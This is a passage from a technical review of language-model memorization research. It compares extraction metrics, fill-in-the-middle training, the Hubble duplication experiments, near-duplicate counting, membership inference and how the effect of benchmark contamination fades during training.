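The 8B model's perplexity on the repeated part fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.5 after 256, but ROUGE-L rose only from 0.176 to 0.183. An ordinary excerpt, without the replacement, produced about the same perplexity and nearly the same ROUGE-L after 8 exposures.

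The researchers recommend placing sensitive text deep in the training window as a defense against extraction. That may work, but their test favored the defense. They prompted the model with the repeated text alone, whereas in training 4,000 other tokens had always come before it. They report no test with filler text in front of the prompt, which would have restored the original position. The fall in perplexity shows that the model had learned a great deal about these passages, and a different prompt might have extracted more of what it learned.

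Adding text before a prompt can change whether a passage is extractable from a model. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50,000 passages from the web. They measured the probability of each passage's true continuation after the prompt alone, and again with a related or unrelated document before the prompt. The added document made some passages extractable and a larger number unextractable. Most of these passages were close to the extraction threshold. The added document affected the results much less with 128-token prompts than with 32-token prompts.

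### Buckets of equal difficulty

The second ETH Zurich study, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, used larger buckets and prepared them more carefully. The researchers took English Gutenberg books, stripped out license notices and other standard text, and cut part of each book into passages of 4,096 tokens. They then scored every passage with a model trained only on web pages.

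From each book, the researchers kept the passage with the highest perplexity, because the model would probably predict a passage well if web pages already contained it. They discarded passages with perplexity above 500, which were mostly indexes, scanning errors and odd formatting, and removed near-duplicates. They split the remaining 33,720 excerpts into 12 buckets of 2,810, which received 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64, 96 and 128 exposures.

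The researchers also balanced the buckets by prior perplexity, measured with the web-only model. The bucket averages were all about 36.9, and the highest and lowest differed by about 0.0005, far less than a random shuffle would normally produce.

Balancing does a similar job to difference-in-differences. That method is of little use for a model trained from scratch, because its starting weights are random and its scores before training say almost nothing about which texts are difficult. A separate model provides a better estimate. If prior perplexity has a linear relationship with the final score and a correlation *r* with it, balancing reduces the variance of a comparison between buckets of *n* and *m* texts to about

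$$(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{n}+\tfrac{1}{m}\right)$$

where σ is again the standard deviation of scores across texts. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 36 percent of its original value. Each bucket of 2,810 would then be as informative as an unbalanced one of about 7,800.

Buckets with the same mean perplexity can still differ, because one may contain more very easy passages, which are the most likely to be extracted. The results also may not apply to typical prose, because the experiment uses the hardest passage from each book.

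### Left to right or filling a gap

This study aimed to compare two ways of training. Ordinary models read text from left to right. Many coding models also learn to fill gaps, because programmers often insert code between existing lines. To teach this, developers cut a document at two random points and move the middle section to the end, marking the pieces with special tokens. The model still predicts one token at a time, but when it reaches the middle section it can use the text from both sides.

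The researchers trained two 3B models, one to predict text from left to right and one to fill gaps, on about 103 billion tokens each. About 5 percent of the tokens came from the books. For the gap-filling model, the researchers rearranged half of the web pages and every copy of every book excerpt, choosing new cut points for each copy. The two models performed about equally well on general benchmarks, although the left-to-right model predicted Wikipedia text slightly better.

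#### The probability of an exact continuation

The main test was probabilistic extraction, which Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. It measures how likely a model is to produce the exact continuation when it samples its output at random, as chatbots usually do, instead of using greedy decoding. For a target of *M* tokens, this probability is

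$$p = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_M$$

where *q*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th true token after the prompt and all the true tokens before it. Researchers can calculate *p* in one pass without generating any text. They commonly let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, in which case a single true token outside the top 40 makes *p* zero.

Greedy decoding can miss text that is quite easy to extract. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a Pythia model got the first 36 tokens of an email right. It ranked the true 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and the output diverged from the email. With random sampling, the model would produce all 50 tokens 16.2 percent of the time.

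The choice between these tests can also change which model appears to memorize more. On 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had a higher probabilistic extraction rate for any given number of attempts.

#### Which model memorized more?

In the ETH Zurich study, each test used a 100-token prompt and a 32-token target. The researchers took ten windows from random positions in each excerpt and called a target extractable if *p* was at least 0.1 percent. They also had the models generate text and scored it with ROUGE-L.

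| Measure | Left-to-right model | Gap-filling model |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with *p* of at least 0.1% | 3,279 | 2,230 |
| Mean ROUGE-L | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| True tokens among the 40 most probable | 86.2% | 87.1% |

The left-to-right model had 47 percent more extractable targets than the gap-filling model, but the gap-filling model scored higher on both of the other measures. Ten windows from each of the 33,720 excerpts make 337,200 targets, so the extraction rates were about 1.0 percent for the left-to-right model and about 0.7 percent for the gap-filling model.

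The result also depended on the number of exposures. Extraction from the left-to-right model rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Extraction from the gap-filling model started lower but rose more steadily, and at 128 exposures it was higher than from the left-to-right model on 32-token targets.

The researchers suggest that the left-to-right model trains on the same long sequence with every copy of an excerpt, which makes a few long continuations very probable. The gap-filling model trains on each excerpt in many arrangements, so it learns more pieces but joins fewer of them into a long exact passage. This explanation fits the distribution of *p* at 128 exposures, where more targets had a moderate probability under the gap-filling model and more had a very high probability under the left-to-right model.

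The difference in mean ROUGE-L is weaker evidence, because it is only 0.008 and ROUGE-L also reflects general writing style. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, two 8B models differed by 0.009 on excerpts with one exposure, where neither showed any recall, although those continuations were much longer, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The gap-filling model's lead in the share of outputs with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 is more convincing, because it grew with the number of exposures. The study trained only one 3B model of each kind, so some of the difference could come from random variation between runs, but a pair of 1B models showed the same general pattern.

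Both models recalled far more when the researchers tested the first window of each excerpt instead of random windows. This is consistent with the offset effect and helps explain why the extraction rates in the main test were so low.

With gap-filling, the model still depended on preceding text. When the researchers used the gap-filling format and put all 100 tokens of context after the gap, perplexity on the target averaged 60. With all 100 tokens before it, perplexity was 28. Replacing the text before the gap with a passage from another book almost eliminated recall, while replacing the text after it reduced recall much less.

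### How strict is 0.1 percent?

A fixed probability threshold is stricter for long targets. The average probability per token needed to reach 0.1 percent over *M* tokens is

$$0.001^{1/M}$$

This is a geometric mean, the constant per-token probability that would give the same product. It is 80.6 percent for the 32-token targets in the gap-filling study and 87.1 percent for the 50-token targets that Cooper and colleagues used. The 32-token test would have needed a threshold of about 1.2 percent (0.871³²) to be equally strict per token.

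The difference in passage length can decide whether a text counts as memorized. In the first ETH Zurich study, the 8B model had a perplexity of 1.23 on excerpts with 16 exposures, which is an average probability of 81 percent per token. At that level, a 32-token passage has a total probability of 0.14 percent and counts as memorized, while a 50-token passage has a total probability of about 0.003 percent and falls far below the threshold.

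The gap-filling model needed more exposures to overtake the left-to-right model as the targets grew from 20 tokens to 30, 40 and 50. Reporting only the 20-token targets could therefore have led to a different conclusion about the same two models than reporting only the 50-token targets.

Other studies apply the word "extractable" to much less probable text. Satvaty and colleagues used a limit of about 1 in 9 million for 32 tokens, or 61 percent per token. That was reasonable for studying how the probability changes with context, but their rates cannot be compared with rates based on a limit of 1 in 1,000.

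The right threshold depends on the probability a model assigns to unmemorized text. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In the published example, a novel with about 62,000 test windows, no continuation had a probability above a trillionth of a percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. A threshold of 0.1 percent is therefore very cautious for ordinary prose and 50-token targets. Shorter targets are easier to guess and need their own check, which a control bucket would provide.

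Even a well-chosen threshold misses text that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of continuations that differed from the true one by a few tokens. On Wikipedia text, this raised the share of extractable sequences for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. The model had no chance of reproducing some sequences exactly, but reproduced them almost exactly more than 85 percent of the time.

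### Reporting the probe

These results suggest how to make extraction rates comparable. A study should use the same targets for every prompt length and report where in the training window each prompt and target begins. It should test both openings and later passages, since a rate based only on openings could greatly overstate recall from a random page, and a rate based only on later passages could greatly understate recall of openings. The target length, decoding method and matching rule should stay the same across buckets and models. The baseline for ROUGE-L or perplexity should come from control texts tested at the same lengths.

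No single threshold suits every purpose. A company worried about leaked phone numbers may care about a 1 percent chance of a short match, while a copyright case may depend on long passages. If researchers publish the probability of every true token, others can apply any threshold, or any shorter target length, without running the model again. They would still need generated text to calculate ROUGE-L.

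### What counts as a repetition?

The number of exposures can be ambiguous too. In the left-to-right runs, 128 exposures meant 128 identical copies of a document. In the gap-filling runs, the 128 copies were cut at different points, and the researchers note that they cannot trace how often the model trained on a given passage in a given arrangement.

Most short passages nevertheless stayed in one piece. A prompt and target together took up 132 of an excerpt's 4,096 tokens. If the two cuts fall at random, the chance that neither lands inside this stretch is

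$$\left(1-\frac{131}{4095}\right)^2 \approx 0.94$$

About 120 of the 128 copies kept the passage intact. The text in front of it varied more, because a passage in the middle section came after the end of the excerpt. The lower extraction rate at most exposure counts is therefore probably due less to broken passages than to this changing context and the different training format.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, also planted broken-up and reordered copies of their 100-token sequences in the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B. Copies cut into 20-token pieces, with one random token between pieces, had 83 percent of the effect of exact copies on memorization. That figure fell to 70 percent with ten random tokens between pieces, and to 48 percent when the pieces were scattered separately through the training data. Reordered copies also increased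 memorization.

These percentages come from short sequences and a test that detects membership rather than recitation, so they may not apply to an 8,000-token excerpt. The group found a similar pattern when it measured approximate extraction. Still, 100 exact copies of a passage do not amount to the same exposure as 100 rearranged copies. For a count to be meaningful, researchers need to record where each copy was cut, what text came before it and whether its pieces stayed in order.

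## Random duplication in full pretraining: the Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using as controls both held-out texts and, at each size, a twin model that never trained on any of the test texts. They chose at random which texts to insert and how many copies of each, and removed matching documents from the rest of the training data. They also published the models, the data and many intermediate checkpoints. Hubble is therefore the best available standard for judging cheaper experiments, including those that use continued pretraining.

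The Hubble models mainly show that memorization depends on the size of the corpus and when the copies appear, as well as how many there are. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a larger corpus, and a 1B model forgot texts whose copies all came early in training. Continued pretraining places every copy late and close to the others, so it probably overstates how much a model would retain from the same number of copies scattered through pretraining.

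### Eight models and two controls

The core experiment has eight models, one for each combination of size (1B or 8B), corpus (100 or 500 billion tokens) and condition (standard or perturbed). The standard models train only on filtered web pages. The perturbed models train on nearly the same pages in the same order, with the test texts added. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one.

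The test texts include 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books and recent Wikipedia articles, real and invented biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly gave each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, or only 0, 1, 16 or 256 if the collection was small. For every text with 256 copies, about 2 texts had 64 copies, 5 had 16, 10 had 4, 10 had 1, and 28 had none. The groups with many copies can be small because a model's scores on strongly memorized texts vary little.

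The copies total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger. A share this low avoids the harm that heavy repetition can do to a model's general abilities.

The two controls measure different effects. The invented biographies all follow one template, with sentences such as "Dora was born in Phoenix, Arizona." The perturbed models learned this template from the biographies in their training data, so they assigned even biographies with zero copies a higher probability than the standard models did. Subtracting the zero-copy score removes the effect of this general learning and leaves the effect of a biography's own copies. Subtracting the standard model's score instead gives the effect of inserting the whole collection.

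### Inserting a text

Before inserting any texts, Wei and colleagues searched the corpus for existing copies of them. For texts of up to 40 tokens, they looked for the whole text. For longer ones, they looked for stretches half as long as the text, starting at every quarter of its length. For a 200-token passage, for example, they searched for tokens 1–100, 51–150 and 101–200. They deleted any document that contained a match. Very short texts, such as many benchmark questions, would have matched too many unrelated documents, so the researchers dropped these texts instead of the documents.

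This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 percent of the total. The researchers read through the matches and found few false positives. That check can't reveal copies the search missed, such as a web page that quotes 80 tokens of the passage.

They then added each copy in three steps:

1. They picked a random training sequence from the standard run. A sequence is 2,048 tokens long and consists of documents joined end to end, with a special marker between them.
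2. They picked a gap between two documents and inserted the text there, with a marker on either side.
3. They trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the inserted text.

No sequence received more than one inserted text. An insertion displaced only about 100 tokens on average, so the standard and perturbed models are closely matched, like the pairs Huang and colleagues made from Pythia checkpoints. But the Hubble models differ from the start of training, so neither has prior exposure to the inserted texts, except through any copies the search missed.

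The procedure also puts copies of a text at different places in the training window, after unrelated documents. This makes them more like repeated text on the web than the excerpts in the first ETH Zurich study were, since those always started at the first token of the window. The inserted texts still differ slightly from ordinary documents because they are never split between two sequences, as ordinary documents sometimes are.

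### Do the texts affect one another?

Each perturbed model trains on many kinds of text at once, so a benchmark question with 256 copies could affect how well the model memorizes a biography. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models on 100 billion tokens. One got only the texts related to copyright, another only those related to privacy, and the third only the benchmark questions. Each performed about the same on its own texts as the model trained on all of them.

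Spillover between kinds of text therefore seems small, at least in a 1B model. These runs could not detect spillover within a kind, because related texts stayed together. Such spillover was severe in ELLie, a benchmark about sentences with omitted words. Many ELLie items share the same first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, so they passed the check for duplicates. The shuffle then put some in the zero-copy control bucket and others in buckets with many copies. The perturbed models got more than half of the zero-copy items right, while the standard models scored close to zero on ELLie.

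The researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie to study the effect of corpus size. Without the standard models, they might have mistaken the high control score for a sign that the questions were easy.

### How much does a near-copy count?

ELLie's overlapping items are an extreme case of near-copies, which can make any count of exposures too low.

Shilov and colleagues used continued pretraining to measure how much each near-copy adds to memorization. They generated 200 sequences of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each to decide whether to plant it. Each planted sequence appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. They also trained models on one to ten exact copies to work out how many exact copies had the same effect as the altered ones. Their "exact duplicate equivalent", ρ, is the effect of one near-copy as a fraction of the effect of one exact copy.

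With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 in the models tested, so nine such near-copies had about the same effect as five or six exact copies. With half the tokens replaced, ρ was still 0.13 to 0.19.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept more of the original phrases than a small Llama model's, and had a higher ρ in GPT-Neo (0.34 versus 0.13). Copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements garble the text.

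If near-copies simply add up, a text with *n* exact copies has an effective count of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n + \sum_j \rho_j$$

where the sum runs over its near-copies. This can be far larger than *n*. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. Sequences with about 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 4,000 more near-copies within 14 edits. At that distance, ρ was between 0.6 and 1.0 in the planted sequences, so the effective count would be 3,400 to 5,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers measured ρ with ten copies rather than thousands. Some of these near-copies come from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeat the same sentences with a different name.

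Deleting exact repeats does not solve the problem. Many developers remove any stretch of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, but the group estimates that this would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each of those SlimPajama sequences.

Hubble's search has the same weakness. For a 100-token text, it looked for 50 matching tokens in a row. In an earlier experiment, Shilov and colleagues changed 8 tokens in each copy of a 100-token sequence. The longest shared stretch was 42 tokens on average, so such a search would have missed many of these copies. Yet they had most of the effect of exact copies. A membership test scored 0.84 after training on them, compared with 0.90 for exact copies.

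Some of Hubble's "one-copy" texts may therefore have had several effective exposures, though comparisons between randomly assigned buckets remain fair. Hubble also provides some evidence that the problem is small. Wei and colleagues took passages from Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100. Popular books should have more near-copies on the web, yet the 1B models memorized both groups about equally well, and the 8B models memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Earlier copies are even less likely for invented biographies and for Wikipedia articles newer than the corpus.

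A model can learn facts from paraphrases without learning the wording. In another pair of runs, Wei and colleagues replaced the copies of each invented biography with different paraphrases. The 8B model trained on paraphrases chose the correct missing detail 89 percent of the time when shown the rest of the biography, compared with 100 percent for the model trained on exact copies. When given only the person's name, the paraphrase-trained model did better. An exposure count suited to verbatim memorization may therefore predict the leakage of personal facts poorly.

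### Four copies or sixteen?

The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages, 4 copies had a statistically significant effect on the loss of the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues also gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 100 exactly. On that test, a difference first appeared at 16 copies. No passage had more than 4 but fewer than 16 copies, so the two thresholds could be closer together than these results suggest.

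Four copies were also enough for the models to assign a higher probability to the sentence they had trained on than to a paraphrase of it. A copyright holder who asks whether a model memorized a passage after four copies could therefore get either answer, depending on how memorization is measured.

Whether a model reproduced personal details also depended on the prompt. A model could reproduce a person's long, random ID code when the prompt included the preceding part of the biography, but it wrote a generic sentence when given only the name. Because a prompt can fail to elicit text that the model has memorized, Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on memorization.

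### Zero-copy texts in membership inference

Hubble's control buckets are also useful for evaluating membership inference methods. These evaluations need both texts the model trained on (members) and texts it didn't (non-members). If researchers choose the two sets by date, a method can do well just by recognizing old topics, as Das and colleagues showed.

Hubble randomly assigned texts to be members or zero-copy texts. The two groups therefore have the same dates, subjects and styles on average, so a test that reliably tells them apart must be detecting an effect of training. The standard models provide a further check. They trained on neither group, so any sound test should score about 0.5 on them. A date-based comparison could fail this check badly, because old and new pages differ whether or not a model has trained on them.

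The table shows how well the simplest test, which uses only the model's loss, distinguished passages that were in the training data from passages that were not. The passages come from little-read Gutenberg books, and the number of copies in the training data varied. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the probability that the test ranks a random passage that was in the training data above a random one that was not.

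| Copies | 1B perturbed | 8B perturbed | 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The standard model had trained on none of these passages, but it still scored 0.545 for the bucket with 256 copies. Chance could easily produce that score in such a small bucket. With 100 passages in it and 2,800 in the control bucket, the standard error would be about 0.03.

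On passages included once, the perturbed 8B model scored 0.539. The standard model scored 0.522 on the same passages without having trained on them, so more than half of the perturbed model's margin over 0.5 can't be attributed to that training. The perturbed and standard models scored 0.538 and 0.489 on invented biographies, and 0.529 and 0.506 on questions from the benchmark MMLU. Since the perturbed model scored higher in all three cases, one copy probably does leave a trace, but one far too weak to identify individual texts.

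Model size had a large effect. The 8B model scored about the same at 16 copies as the 1B model did at 64. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* found the same fourfold ratio with a test of verbatim recall. That study used a lower learning rate for its 8B model, while Hubble used one rate for both sizes. Because the ratio was the same anyway, learning rates are less likely to explain the advantage of large models in either study.

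### The same copies in a larger corpus

The perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens had the same inserted texts as those trained on 100 billion, with the same number of copies. At a given number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend training on larger corpora, alongside removing duplicates, to reduce the risks from sensitive text.

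The larger corpus changes several things at once. If a text has 16 copies, they are about 3,000 training steps apart on average in the smaller corpus and 15,000 in the larger. The last copy comes about 2,800 steps before the end of training in the smaller corpus and 14,000 in the larger, so the model trained on the larger corpus has more time to forget it. That model is also a better language model, but this would probably increase memorization, since Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorized more. Forgetting is therefore the most plausible explanation for dilution.

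Wei and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the risk is "determined by" a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If so, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 80 copies in 500 billion. Finding weaker memorization in the larger corpus at equal counts does not establish this.

A simple model of forgetting, which is not in their paper, shows when the stronger claim would hold. Suppose that each copy adds an amount *a* to a text's memorization score and that this contribution then fades exponentially, falling to 37 percent after τ steps. If *k* copies fall at random over a run of *T* steps, the expected score at the end is

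$$\text{score} = a\,k\,\frac{\tau}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/\tau}\right)$$

When forgetting is fast compared with the length of the run, the score is close to *akτ/T*, so only the frequency *k/T* matters. When forgetting is slow, the score is close to *ak*, so only the number of copies matters. Hubble's runs had 48,000 steps on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger. If τ were 10,000 steps, the larger corpus would reduce the score by a factor of 4.9, almost the ratio of the corpus sizes. If τ were 100,000, the factor would be only 2.1, and 33 copies in the larger corpus would match 16 in the smaller.

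In real memorization, the effects of copies do not simply add up. Lesci and colleagues also found that the effect of a single exposure in the larger Pythia models leveled off instead of fading away. If some of the effect is permanent, dilution will become less effective as corpora grow.

### Copies at the start and at the end

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens. Two received all the copies in either the first or the second half of training, and the other four received them within a single quarter of training.

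Every model trained on the same number of copies. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized the texts by any of the researchers' measures. The model with all its copies in the last quarter memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose copies were spread over the whole run.

Checkpoints tested every 2,000 steps show how forgetting progressed. Scores on texts with 256 copies rose during training on the copies, peaked at the last copy, and then declined. The first-quarter model trained for another 36,000 steps after the last copy, on about 75 billion tokens of other text.

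Late copies had more effect even though the learning rate was lower by then, which made the updates they caused smaller. The rate was close to its peak of 0.0004 for most of the first quarter of training and fell from about 0.0001 to 0.00004 during the last quarter. The large updates that followed the early copies may have contributed to the forgetting, as Lesci and colleagues suggested for Pythia.

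The simple forgetting model predicts the same pattern. With τ at 10,000 steps, copies confined to the first quarter of the run would leave about 8 percent of the score left by copies spread over the whole run. Copies confined to the last quarter would leave 2.8 times the score left by the spread copies.

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training. This seems sensible, but they tested it only on 1B-parameter models, and larger Pythia models retained memorized text for longer. A model that fails a memorization test may also still contain the information, as the ID codes in the biographies show.

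### Implications for continued pretraining

A typical continued-pretraining experiment resembles the last-quarter run, but concentrates the copies into far fewer steps. In the last-quarter run, a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 47 steps over 12,000 steps. Singh and colleagues fitted all six copies of a Wikipedia page into 50 steps and tested the model right afterward.

Under the simple formula, almost nothing fades in 50 steps, so six copies would count as nearly six. If the same copies were spread over a 48,000-step pretraining run, with τ again at 10,000, they would leave about a fifth of that effect, and over 238,500 steps about 1/24. The real ratios could be quite different, but the short run fairly clearly overstates the effect of the same number of copies in full pretraining. The high learning rate and dense insertion in the Llama experiment probably increased this bias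 further.

This does not matter if the question is about late training. To draw conclusions about pretraining, researchers should keep training on other text after the last copy and test the model at several points. They should also vary the spacing between copies while keeping the number of copies fixed. If memorization after six copies drops by half over the next thousand steps, a score from the end of the injection phase is weak evidence about a long pretraining run.

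Researchers could also use Hubble to calibrate continued-pretraining experiments, which need less compute. They could insert the same texts, with the same number of copies, into a short continued-pretraining run on the standard 8B model. That model has had almost no prior exposure to the texts, because the search removed matching documents from its corpus too. Comparing the result with the perturbed 8B model would show how much the short run exaggerates memorization, and for which kinds of text. Repeating this with different learning rates and spacings might identify the settings whose results come closest to those of full pretraining.

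### Larger models and corpora

Hubble does not directly test models with 70 billion parameters or training on trillions of tokens. Its largest corpus has 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the roughly 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1. Hubble also includes only one model for each combination of size, corpus and condition, so it does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

Compute is the main obstacle to a larger version. Training one 8B model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours. If compute grows in proportion to parameters times tokens, a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 10 million GPU-hours on the same hardware, and its twin would need another 10 million.

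Extrapolation is risky because larger models need fewer copies, while larger corpora can raise the number needed. Going from 1B to 8B parameters cut the number by a factor of about four, and going from 8B to 70B is a similar increase in size. A corpus 30 times larger could raise the number by a factor of up to 30, if relative frequency is what matters. In that case, and if the larger model again cuts the number by about four, a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about seven times as many copies as Hubble's 8B model. If dilution mostly stops beyond 500 billion tokens, it would need fewer copies than the 8B model.

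## Repeated test questions and how their effect fades

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Researchers can measure how much contamination inflates scores by running a repetition experiment in which they train a model on repeated test questions and measure its accuracy on them.

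Raising a test score usually takes fewer copies than making a model recite a page, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by assigning the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that four copies of a question could raise accuracy by 16 percentage points. But most of the gain faded as the model continued training on other text, so the result of such an experiment depends heavily on when the test takes place.

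### Up to 144 copies of a question

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks covering subjects such as school science, common sense and reading comprehension. They then divided the questions into groups of 2,000 to 10,000, each with the same mix of benchmarks. In four of the groups, each question appeared in training 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on the group, always with the correct answer and at random positions. (The paper's results table gives 32 copies instead of 36.) Another 10,000 questions served as the control.

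The researchers measured training length against the Chinchilla rule, which says that about 20 training tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. For the smallest model, one "Chinchilla" is about 2.5 billion tokens. These are the accuracies after one Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
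| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

With four copies of each test question, the gain over held-out questions grew from 6 points in the smallest model to 16 in the two largest. With 144 copies, the gain shrank as model size increased, from 54 points to 43. All four models got about 96 percent of the repeated questions right, but the larger ones started from a higher score and so had less room to improve. Their smaller gain therefore doesn't show that they memorized less.

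The larger models in the table also trained on more text. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, the gain from four copies rose from 5 points in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. More training text reduced the gain. In the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points after two Chinchillas and nothing detectable after 15. The decline was not perfectly steady, since the table implies a gain of only 15 points after one Chinchilla.

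### How the gain fades

To observe forgetting directly, Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on all the copies of the test questions between the first and second Chinchilla, then continued training on other text. After one more Chinchilla, the model was still more accurate on every group of repeated questions than on the control group. After five more, they found no difference in accuracy between any repeated group and the control, and called the contamination "completely forgotten".

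That may be too strong for the questions with 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All*, which has the same lead author, repeated the experiment in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five Chinchillas of other text, as the paper says it was in the original study. The effect of four copies was also significant, while those of 12 and 36 were not. The researchers attribute this to differences between the groups of questions, but chance could also produce such a pattern. With four groups and 90 percent confidence intervals, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

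A null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. If the 144-copy group had 2,000 questions, as it did in the replication, the 90 percent interval for its gain over the control would be about plus or minus 2 percentage points. The model could still have learned the answers to a few dozen questions from the copies.

New text was important for forgetting. When the model cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, the gap in loss between repeated and held-out questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Training for many epochs on a small collection should therefore lead to less forgetting than ordinary pretraining.

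Questions whose copies came mostly early in training gained the least, as expected. Questions whose copies were spread evenly over the run gained the most, more than those whose copies were bunched near the end. If each copy added a fixed amount that then faded, the questions with late copies would have gained the most.

#### The role of weight decay

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, the small term in the AdamW optimizer that shrinks every weight at each step. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ. The share of an update made at step *s* that directly remains at step *t* is

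$$w = \prod_{i=s+1}^{t}(1-\eta_i\lambda) \approx e^{-\lambda\sum_i \eta_i}$$

At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, 37 percent of an update remains after 33,000 steps and 5 percent after 100,000. Bordt and colleagues tried four weight decay values in the smallest model. Stronger weight decay sped up forgetting, and in each case the model forgot faster than the formula alone would predict.

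If that holds in general, the formula gives a minimum rate of forgetting for models too expensive to experiment on. Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo 7B has probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent. These estimates are speculative. The researchers acknowledge that an early update can still influence the final model by changing the course of later training, even after its direct contribution has decayed.

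### Continuing from OLMo checkpoints

Bordt and colleagues also continued the pretraining of two partly trained OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and inserted every question from four benchmarks into the training data four times. Average accuracy immediately rose by 15 points in the 1B model and 17 points in the 7B model.

The 1B model lost 96 percent of this gain within about 3,500 steps, or 1 percent of its remaining training. The 7B model lost 87 percent over 25,000 steps, or 13 percent of its remaining training. By then its scores on the WinoGrande and ARC-Easy benchmarks were no longer significantly above their original level, while its scores on HellaSwag and PIQA were still about 2 points higher.

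The two forgetting curves nearly coincided after Bordt and colleagues stretched the 1B curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the models' sizes. This suggests that a model with six times as many parameters needs about six times as many tokens to forget. Two models are too few to establish such a rule, but Lesci and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models retained memorized text for longer.

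This experiment used whole benchmarks, so it had no held-out questions. The researchers instead compared each model's scores before and after the insertion. The initial rise could therefore be partly due to something other than memorized answers.

### Memorized answers or practice at the task?

Training on test questions can teach a model the test's format, the kind of reasoning it requires or the usual style of a correct answer. The model might then do better on questions it has never seen. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. They distinguish this from training on the test data itself and show that training on the test task distorts comparisons between models.

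Held-out questions from the same test separate the two effects. If the effects simply add up, then

$$\text{gain on repeated questions} = \text{practice} + \text{item memory}$$

$$\text{gain on held-out questions} = \text{practice}$$

and the difference between the two gains is the effect of memorizing particular questions. A different test on a similar subject is a poor substitute, because practice may help only with the original test's format.

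In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how much the balance can vary. They tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks included MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. They trained some models on exact copies of the questions and others on "semantic duplicates", which have the same meaning but different wording.

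| Training questions | Gain on the trained half | Gain on the held-out half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | about 20 points | about 20 points | about 0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 17 points | 2 points | 15 points |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 9 points | 7 points | 2 points |

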